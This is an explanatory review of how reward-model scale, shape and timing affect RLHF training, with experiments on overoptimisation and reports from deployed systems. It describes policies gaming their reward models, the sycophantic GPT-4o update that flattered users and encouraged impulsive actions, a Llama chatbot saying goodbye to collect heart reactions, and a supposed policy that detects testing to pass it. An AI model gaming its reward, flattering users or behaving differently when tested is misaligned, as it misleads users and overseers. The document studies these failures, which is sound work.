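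The trained models' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, so the best model had about a 56% chance of winning a vote against the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the original model, which had a rating of 1,178. One of those four, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, was the largest model in the experiment.

Pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted the final ratings, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with them. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no correlation with those ratings, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted its results better than its average did. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

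The figure of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine reward models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures before identifying the best ones. The benchmark's votes and the final ratings both came from Chatbot Arena, so the comparison favours reward models that match the tastes of its visitors. The training method used only the order of the scores, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy predicts the result when the size of the gaps between scores matters.

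Malik and colleagues trained the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT using 17 reward models and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which reward scale does matter. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks, and a version trained by direct preference optimisation scored 60.3. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the version trained by direct preference optimisation.

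Even this weak relationship did not hold when the reward model and the policy had different origins. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy despite high benchmark scores, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

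Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to the mismatch between policy and reward model. Scale is another possible cause. They used a β of 0.05 and repeated the failed runs at 0.0325, a factor of 1.5 lower. In the one-word study, the spread of scores differed between reward models by a factor of about 100. Unless the training code standardised the rewards, some reward models may have needed a very different β. Malik and colleagues also cite evidence that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses affects training.

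Zang and colleagues report a stronger relationship, but for a narrower question. They took five reward models that had done well in their tests and five that had done badly, and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one with the kinds of changes used in the tests. GPT-5 judged how often the policy trained with changes beat the one trained on clean data. The worse a reward model had done in the tests, the less often its policy trained with changes won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation. The comparison also measures only how much the changes harmed each reward model's own policy, so a reward model that was equally poor with and without them would show no harm.

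Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models, including six of the nine that Frick and colleagues used for training. Among these six, the models most robust to the ten changes did not produce the best policies. None of the ten changes significantly lowered Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's confidence on chat questions, yet the policy trained with it was no better than the original Llama model. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the largest effect size of the 26 for translation, but its policy was clearly better than the original.

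## Training runs that change the scale, shape or timing of the reward

Researchers can test a reward model's effect on a policy more directly by training a policy on it and evaluating the result. They call the learned reward model the proxy and evaluate the policy with a judge they trust more. The judges are sometimes people, but more often a stronger language model or a "gold" reward model, whose scores the researchers treat as the true reward. In the usual design, the gold model also replaces the human annotators. It labels the comparisons used to train the proxy, then scores the policy's outputs throughout the policy's training.

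### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to measure overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL.

KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the divergence reaches 20 nats and falls to zero at 148 nats. Under the formula, whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

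The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. The size of the policy mattered less. Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as those of smaller policies.

In these experiments, a KL penalty affected how far a policy moved from its starting point. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving the penalty weight β, so a pure change of reward scale should also affect how far the policy moves without raising the gold score at a given divergence. A better reward model or a better-shaped reward should instead raise the gold score at the same divergence, or raise its peak.

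*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. It fitted the same formula, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

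Çağatan and Akgün compared the KL penalty with a bonus for keeping the policy random. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty worked well, every model with the bonus soon overoptimised. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak without making the peak higher. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

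### Changing only the scale

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of transforming a reward model's scores before training on them. They use "reward shaping" for any such transformation, not just potential shaping. In their main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over prompts from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length.

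| Transformation of the scores | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescale so the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The best checkpoints, including the one with no transformation, are all within about 3 points of each other, so most of the difference at the end of training comes from how far each policy declined after its peak. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, PAR, does not improve peak performance.

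Standardising scores and rescaling them to between 0 and 1 are both linear, so at any moment they keep the relative gaps between scores. Yet standardising ended with a win rate of almost 0% and rescaling with 67%, probably because of the difference in scale. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 20, an improvement of one standard deviation is worth 1 after standardising but only 0.1 after rescaling, so the same KL penalty weighs ten times as much relative to the rescaled reward. The win rate also improved when Fu and colleagues left the rewards alone and raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

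Clipping failed even though it limits the rewards. The limits followed the running mean and standard deviation, so they could rise along with the policy's scores.

Reward size also affects PPO through its critic, a network that predicts the return. Doubling all rewards and predictions quadruples the critic's squared error. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was more stable with bounded rewards. The formula for the best penalised policy does not include this effect.

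### GRPO without the division

GRPO normalises each response's reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages that response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with Dr. GRPO, a version that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Response length grew more slowly during training than with standard GRPO, and wrong answers on test benchmarks were substantially shorter.

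The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from no longer dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by response length. Dividing by length gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. For example, a penalty of 1 becomes 0.01 per token over 100 tokens but only 0.001 over 1,000. Removing that division is the more likely reason that wrong answers became shorter.

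*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes dividing by the standard deviation as giving nearly decided prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rare response. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct answer gets 0.38. The average absolute advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the averages are 0.22 and 0.5. Dividing therefore raises the lopsided group's average from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

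Another distortion arises because groups with all answers correct or all wrong give no signal. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the groups of eight that do give a signal have an average success rate of 18%, so a wrong answer is scored further below average than it should be. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

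RLOO, another common method, subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this gives the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by G/(G − 1) for a group of G responses, or about 1.14 for a group of eight. Unlike GRPO, both RLOO and Dr. GRPO keep the reward model's scale.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

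A policy can improve slowly even when its reward model ranks every response correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives the starting policy's responses nearly equal scores, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly. Training makes a response more likely according to how far its score exceeds the average, so low variance in the scores leads to small updates.

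Suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Reward model B scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, which puts the two lower responses in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 67%. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, the first steps of training raise the true reward about 50 times as fast on B as on A.

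In this example, multiplying A's scores by 50 would close the gap. Rescaling works less well when a reward model barely distinguishes the policy's usual responses but scores some rare text 10 points higher. Multiplying by 50 would then also raise that lead to 500 points, which is dangerous if the high score is a mistake.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give another policy's responses nearly equal scores, so different starting policies can need different reward models. This could be one reason that Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with high benchmark scores failed to improve their Tulu policy. However, the theorem concerns how quickly the true reward rises, and high variance can also help a policy exploit an error in the reward model faster.

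### Bounded and curved rewards

The method that Fu and colleagues propose, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces a response's score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the starting model's response to the same prompt. By default, they average this over ten reference responses. The result is the reward model's own estimate of the chance that the new response beats the reference. An improvement from 0 to 1 point above the reference is worth 0.23, while an improvement from 6 to 7 points is worth only 0.0016. The policy gains little by chasing extreme scores.

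This suits a reward model whose high scores are its least reliable. In the experiments with Gemma2-2B, the estimated chance of beating the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 80%. Once the estimate passed that point, the actual win rate dropped. The decline began at a raw score of about 6 under four of the methods in the table, including no transformation. PAR and rescaling to between 0 and 1 kept the score below that level.

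Some of Fu and colleagues' evidence suggests that the shape of the curve matters as well as its scale. PAR reached about the same raw score as training with the larger KL penalty, but had a higher win rate. They also tried a bounded function that rises slowly at first and steeply later. The policy trained with it learned more slowly than with PAR and then began to exploit the reward model. When they trained for a second pass over the data, PAR held up, while rescaling to between 0 and 1 did not. PAR's lead after one pass was modest, though. They claim in the abstract that it beats competing methods by at least 5 percentage points, but in the table it leads rescaling to between 0 and 1 by 3.8 points.

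Subtracting the reference score is essential when the transformation is curved. Otherwise, the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt changes how much an improvement is worth. If typical scores are near 0 on one prompt and near 4 on another, the sigmoid makes a one-point improvement worth 0.23 on the first and 0.011 on the second. Every curve that Fu and colleagues tested did better with the subtraction, and a single reference response was enough.

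Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a different curve from the goal of producing good responses. If a response counts as good when it beats a reference, its reward should be the logarithm of the probability that it is good:

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This log-sigmoid reward also flattens for high scores, but it has no lower limit. A response 4 points below the reference gets −4.02, and improving a very poor response still raises the reward substantially.

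The log-sigmoid preserves the order of responses to each prompt when there is a single reward model, but it can change the order when the scores of two reward models are added. This is because very good performance on one measure no longer makes up for a serious failure on the other. Suppose one model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, both relative to a reference. Response A scores 4 and −4, and response B scores 0 on both. Their plain sums are equal, but their log-sigmoid sums are −4.04 for A and −1.39 for B. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the two are independent, B has a 25% chance of being good in both respects and A has a 2% chance.

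In the Gemma2-2B experiment, the log-sigmoid produced the best single checkpoint, at 72.2%, but the policy had fallen to 47.6% by the end of training. Fu and colleagues centred the log-sigmoid on the 85th percentile of the reference scores, whereas PAR used the reference scores themselves, so the log-sigmoid curve began to flatten at a higher score. It is also twice as steep at its centre. Because of these differences, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

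None of these curves affects a method that uses only the order of the scores. Fu and colleagues note that online direct preference optimisation is one such method, because its reward model only picks the better of two responses. They also found that PAR improved results with GRPO only slightly, late in training.

### Regularising the reward model

A developer can also change how the reward model learns. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the usual loss keeps pushing the scores of chosen and rejected responses apart. The last layer's weights hardly grow during training, so the network widens the gaps mainly by enlarging its internal states, and it enlarges them unevenly. The researchers argue that this unevenness is the main cause of poor performance on new data.

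Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (mean score of all responses in the batch)².

BSR's push on every score depends only on the batch mean, although the paper says that it pushes each score towards zero in proportion to its size. A batch with scores of 100 and −100 therefore has no penalty, and moving a chosen response up and the rejected one down by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged. BSR restrains the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores without affecting comparisons, but not the gaps within pairs. It did make the internal states more even in the paper's measurements, so it may work less directly than the paper describes.

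To test BSR, Hong and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models. On new prompts, an ordinary reward model agreed with the gold model on about 85% of pairs when the same 17 models wrote the responses, and on about 79% when four other models did. Reward models with BSR agreed with the gold model most often, whether the prompts and the models writing the responses were familiar or new.

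When a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy was trained with RLOO, its gold score stopped rising in the second half of training under the ordinary reward model but continued to rise under the BSR model.

A final experiment used reward models with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 2.6% before reinforcement learning, 8.4% after training on the ordinary reward model and 9.0% after training on the one with BSR. The "7% increase" in the paper's abstract is the relative change from 8.4% to 9.0%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. BSR had a much larger effect on the average length of answers, which fell by about 39%, from 2,180 with the ordinary model to 1,337.

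This last comparison is less controlled than the one with the gold model, because the ordinary reward model was another team's published version. On the RM-Bench test, BSR raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 52.1% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 85.0%, leaving total accuracy almost unchanged. A change in reward scale could also explain part of the training results, if BSR narrows the spread of scores. Retuning β for each reward model would test this.

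### Removing one bias and gaining another

Many developers try to correct a known fault, such as a preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. They call this bias substitution. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change.

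The length penalty changes the relative value of answers, so it changes the reward's shape. It may also change the weight of the reward model's scores. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 2 within a group and the penalty has one of 4. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of about 4.5. GRPO divides by this larger number, which reduces the reward model's contribution by more than half. This reduction alone is unlikely to explain the result, because training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, and a weaker version of the same training should not have moved them much either.

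Shorter answers may simply leave less room for doubts and reasoning. That would still be a loss, and a test of the reward model's length preference would not detect it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of outputs can always distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the true reward of every output is known. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with the evidence needed to rule out bias substitution and overcorrection. In the study of direct alignment algorithms, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

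The effect of removing a bias from a reward model can also be separated from the effect of the resulting change in scale. Suppose a preference for length accounts for 36% of the variance in the model's scores. Removing it leaves 64% of the variance and therefore 80% of the standard deviation, which has the same effect as raising β by a quarter. Multiplying the corrected scores by 1.25 restores the original standard deviation. Comparing the original model with this rescaled version shows the effect of removing the bias, while comparing the corrected versions with and without rescaling shows the effect of scale. The standard deviations match only on the outputs used to calculate them, and may differ once the policy has changed.

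Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies, through training or best-of-n sampling, to find biases that replace the corrected one. Researchers should then measure confidence, flattery and correctness as well as length.

### Penalising steep gradients

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and changes the path of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that many exploitable errors are narrow peaks, where a small change to a response causes a large change in its score. For example, a particular format might persuade a language model acting as a judge to accept a wrong answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* subtracts a penalty from the expected learned reward J:

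J − γ‖∇J‖².

Here γ is the weight of the penalty, not the discount factor, and ∇J is the gradient, which measures how quickly J changes as the policy's parameters change. The penalty steers training towards regions where the reward is flatter. The method estimates the penalty's effect with little computation by taking a tiny step along the gradient, recalculating the gradient and comparing the two.

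In one run, a Qwen2.5-0.5B policy was trained on maths problems with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answers. The gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge, and the true reward collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this. The paper also reports that, in training on human preferences, the gradient penalty achieved higher win rates than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT.

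The accompanying theory assumes that actions are continuous and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar actions. Neither assumption is straightforward to apply to text. The theory also gives no guarantee against errors that are broad and flat, such as a reward model that overrates all long answers.

Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies J by c but the squared gradient by c². Doubling the rewards therefore halves the relative weight of a KL penalty but doubles that of a gradient penalty. Rescaling the reward model alone could change how the two penalties compare at fixed settings.

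### Spreading a score over tokens

A reward model usually gives one score at the end of a response, which doesn't show how much each token contributed to it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan et al., 2024) divides the score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights. These weights measure how much the network draws on each token to calculate the score, and they sum to 1. If a response scores 5 and one token has a weight of 0.2, that token's share is 1.

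Without discounting, adding these shares to the reward multiplies every response's return by the same factor, so the ranking of responses and policies stays the same. Discounting can change the ranking. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a response of 100 tokens has a score of 1. The score adds 0.37 to the return if it all arrives at the end, 0.63 if it is spread evenly and almost 1 if the first few tokens receive it all. Two responses with equal scores could have different returns because the reward model attended to different parts of them.

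Even without discounting, distributing reward according to attention can credit the wrong word. Suppose the second word of a response raises the response's score from 0 to 10, but the reward model puts 90% of its attention on the first word. Standard training credits each word with the rewards from that point on, so the second word gets credit for only 1 of the 10 points it added. The response's total return is still correct, but the training signal for the second word is too weak.

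*RED* (2024) instead scores the response after each token and uses the change in score as that token's reward. If the prompt alone scores 0.5 and the scores after three tokens are 0.2, 1.4 and 2, the rewards are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.6. They sum to 1.5, the final score minus the prompt's score. Without discounting, this is potential shaping, with the score of the unfinished text as the potential. The reward model needs no retraining, and its errors on unfinished text cancel by the end of the response.

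If γ is 1, RED leaves the best policy unchanged, so any benefit must come from faster or steadier learning. Measuring that benefit requires training both methods for the same amount and comparing them at the same divergence. A method that only learns faster can look better early in training and worse later, because it passes the peak of the overoptimisation curve first.

Process rewards can favor solutions with more steps if a developer adds up predictions of success as if they were rewards. Kim and colleagues describe a common way to label a reasoning step, which is to complete the solution many times from that point and count how often it succeeds. If the success rates after three steps are 50%, 80% and 100%, they add up to 2.3. A two-step solution with rates of 50% and 100% gets 1.5, although both solutions end in a correct answer. Rewarding the change in success rate at each step, as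 RED does with scores, removes this bonus for extra steps.

### Feedback after the consequences

Delaying the *judgment* can change which response is preferred. Suppose a customer asks whether a printer works with an old laptop. One assistant wrongly says yes, and another says no. The customer may rate the first assistant higher right after the conversation, but would prefer the second after buying the printer and trying to use it.

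*RLHS* (2025) applies this idea through reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see simulated future outcomes before they judge a response. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, the method significantly increased users' utility compared with training on immediate feedback, while their satisfaction remained high. The paper also reports that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

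The experiment changes both when evaluators judge and what they know. An evaluator who could check the printer's specifications during the conversation might give the right rating without waiting. The result is therefore evidence for better-informed feedback rather than for delay itself. It also depends on the simulation, because a wrong prediction gives the reward model a wrong label. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with complicated causes.

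Kim and colleagues argue that people already imagine the future when they judge unfinished reasoning. If so, immediate feedback should include some of what hindsight adds. But people can anticipate only consequences they have reason to expect, so hindsight helps most when they have no such reason, as with the customer in the example, who believes that the printer will work.

Judging advice in hindsight can also reward luck. If an adviser recommends an investment that succeeds 70% of the time, an evaluator who sees it fail may mark down good advice. Showing the evaluator several possible outcomes would reduce this problem.

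### What gold models and small policies cannot show

Researchers can use a gold model to measure the same policy hundreds of times, but they cannot use it to detect faults that it shares with the proxy. If both overrate long answers, the gold score rises as answers grow longer, and the curve shows no overoptimisation. The gold model's preferences are also easier for the proxy to learn than human preferences, which come from many people who disagree. A gold model gives each response one score, so its preferences contain no cycles, and a similar network may be able to reproduce them closely.

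Language models used as judges can have their own faults, and a win rate ignores how much better one answer is than the other. A policy that gives slightly better answers 99% of the time and dangerous advice the other 1% could win almost every comparison. Human judges don't fully solve the problem either. Fu and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues showing that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people.

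Most of the policies in these experiments have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected overoptimisation, but only over the range of sizes they tested. A more capable policy might exploit errors that a small one could not, for example by writing a program that passes every test by detecting that it is being tested. The experiments on scale and shape also mostly score single replies. They don't test what happens when a developer changes the discount factor, or when a policy can influence which prompts it receives next.

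## What developers report from deployed systems

Companies that run widely used assistants can train larger policies than most of those experiments used, and they see how millions of people respond. Their papers and posts describe some of the ways they handle reward scale and drift. A few also describe rewards that caused unwanted behaviour after release.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

InstructGPT was OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Rankings determine only the differences between the reward model's scores, so OpenAI shifted the scores to make the contractors' own answers average 0.

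The shift could not change the ranking of policies, because each episode ended after one response. It also left each prompt's separate constant unchanged, so it did not make scores comparable between prompts.

OpenAI also tested whether its reward models worked for new judges. Reward models fitted to four of five groups of contractors predicted 72.4% of those groups' choices and 69.6% of the fifth group's. That small drop is weak evidence of how well the models would judge new kinds of responses, and most of the comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

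*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which Meta trained on more than a million comparisons of its own as well as public data. Annotators marked how much better the chosen response was on a four-point scale. Meta changed the loss so that a "significantly better" response had to outscore the rejected one by a wider margin than a slightly better response did. This gives the reward model some information about how far apart scores should be, which plain choices lack, although Meta chose the size of the margins.

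During reinforcement learning, Meta used a response's safety score if the prompt was risky or that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then converted these scores, which lay between 0 and 1, to log-odds and whitened them, which normally means standardising them. It said it did this to make training more stable and to balance the rewards with the KL penalty. The penalty weight β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

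Whitening puts the combined scores on a standard scale, but it can't correct a mismatch between the two reward models. Suppose a response to an ordinary prompt has a safety score of 0.14, or log-odds of −1.8. A safe but unhelpful response with a helpfulness score of 0.10 has log-odds of −2.2, so the response that failed the safety check ranks higher. The formula therefore works well only if safe responses rarely get such low helpfulness scores.

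Reward scale hardly mattered for the first four versions of Meta's chat model, because Meta used only rejection sampling, which trains the model on the highest-scoring responses from best-of-n sampling. Meta later used PPO, where scale does matter.

Meta also tried to limit drift by collecting new comparisons every week, using the latest chat model to write the responses, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses unlike those it has seen. As a check, it scored the chat models with a second, more general reward model trained on public data, and the scores had not diverged from those of the main reward models. Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. But the main reward models were also trained partly on public data, so they could have shared some of the second model's mistakes.

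Meta kept this routine for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Several newer reports describe rewards from more than one source, so the scale of each reward relative to the others matters as well as the overall scale.

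*FLOORA* (2026), about a language model for architectural design, combines a reward model with programmed checks. Only the checks give bounded scores, so the developers normalise the reward model's score first, and they tested several scales for doing so. Suppose the checks favour one floor plan by 0.5 and the reward model favours another by 2. If the raw scores are added, the second plan wins by 1.5. If the reward model's scores are divided by 10 before adding, the first plan wins by 0.3. The developers train with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This cancels a multiplier on the total reward but not one on the reward model's score alone.

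*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), about a model for use inside a company, addresses the constant offset in reward-model scores that can differ between prompts. A program checks whether a response follows the instructions, and a reward model penalises responses that pass but are poor. An earlier version of this method used the same reward-model threshold for every prompt. The developers instead set each prompt's threshold to the average score of eight responses from a larger model. If the reward model scores everything on one prompt 3 points too high, the threshold also rises by 3. This variant gave the best results of those they tried on ruIFEval, an instruction-following test. Fu and colleagues likewise found that subtracting a reference score helped in their experiments with curved rewards.

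Large developers often describe their rewards more loosely. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. Some rewards come from rules, and others from models that judge a response with or without a reference answer. In its post introducing Kimi K2, Moonshot AI says the model acts as its own critic, grading its work against a list of criteria on tasks such as report writing, where no program can check the answer. Training could change the model's grading standards as well as its writing, so higher grades might come from better reports or from more lenient grading.

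Lists of reward sources like these don't show how much an improvement on one task counts against a loss on another, so an outsider can't work out which policy the combined reward would favour. OpenAI's recent posts about ChatGPT mention many reward signals but give no weights, normalisation method or penalty weight. These sources show no standard way of setting reward scale. Meta's 2023 and 2024 reports give more detail about refreshing reward models than any of the newer descriptions do.

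### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

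OpenAI published two accounts of a GPT‑4o update that made the model sycophantic. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

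Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one, even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward is 1 point higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. With a β of 0.5, the best penalised policy gives the honest answer 88% of the time. If a second reward is then added that is 1.5 points higher for the flattering answer, that answer's total reward becomes 0.5 points higher than the honest one's, and the probability of the honest answer drops to 27%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published none.

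The timing of the ratings also matters because a user can rate a reply before finding out whether it was good advice, as in the simulated-hindsight experiments. In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions) seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to launch. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a policy that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattery could do well in them for the same reason it did well in training.

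OpenAI knows some of this directly, including what it changed, how the tests came out and when it withdrew the model. Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible. OpenAI inferred that the balance of rewards was the reason, and it calls this an early assessment. It says that each change had looked beneficial individually and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. In its first account, OpenAI was less cautious and presented the focus on short-term feedback as the cause.

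To find out which change mattered, OpenAI would have to train versions with and without each one. The second account suggests that the combination of changes may have been the problem, and testing every combination of even three changes would take eight versions. Neither account reports training these versions for comparison.

### Changing one weight at a time

Meta has published a comparison of models trained with different reward weights, which is missing from the GPT-4o case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on love reactions and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly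 assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained for love reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the first version. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

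Before training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in love reactions across ten earlier chat models, none of which Meta had trained directly for love reactions. The reward model was still right about the direction after training, since love reactions rose, but the policy's way of getting them had changed. A check against love reactions alone would have rated the worst-behaved version the best.

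The drops in helpfulness are hard to interpret because they are percentages of a reward model's score, and the zero point of that score is arbitrary. A fall of 0.8 is 16% of an average score of 5 but 8% of an average of 10. There was also only one trained model per weight, so some of the differences may be due to chance, although the love reactions, goodbyes and helpfulness scores all changed more at the higher weight.

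This experiment supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it. Like the smaller training runs, it isolates one change, and it shows that giving more weight to user reactions can produce unwanted behaviour even as those reactions improve. It can't show that the thumbs ratings had the same effect in GPT-4o, where other things changed too. The GPT-4o case adds an example of such a failure getting through a major developer's normal release process, which the small experiments can't provide.

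Han and colleagues also describe a difficulty with rewarding long-term satisfaction. They chose love reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But they warn that retention itself, like any signal with no clear link to particular responses, can be much harder to model. When someone stops using a chatbot, for example, the developer still has to work out which earlier replies put them off.

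### A habit that outgrew its reward

OpenAI had better evidence about a later, less serious problem, the overuse of the word "goblin". The word appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses after the release of GPT-5.1, and its use grew further in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as all other responses.

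OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This evidence is more direct than the evidence about GPT-4o because it shows that a specific reward favoured the unwanted behaviour.

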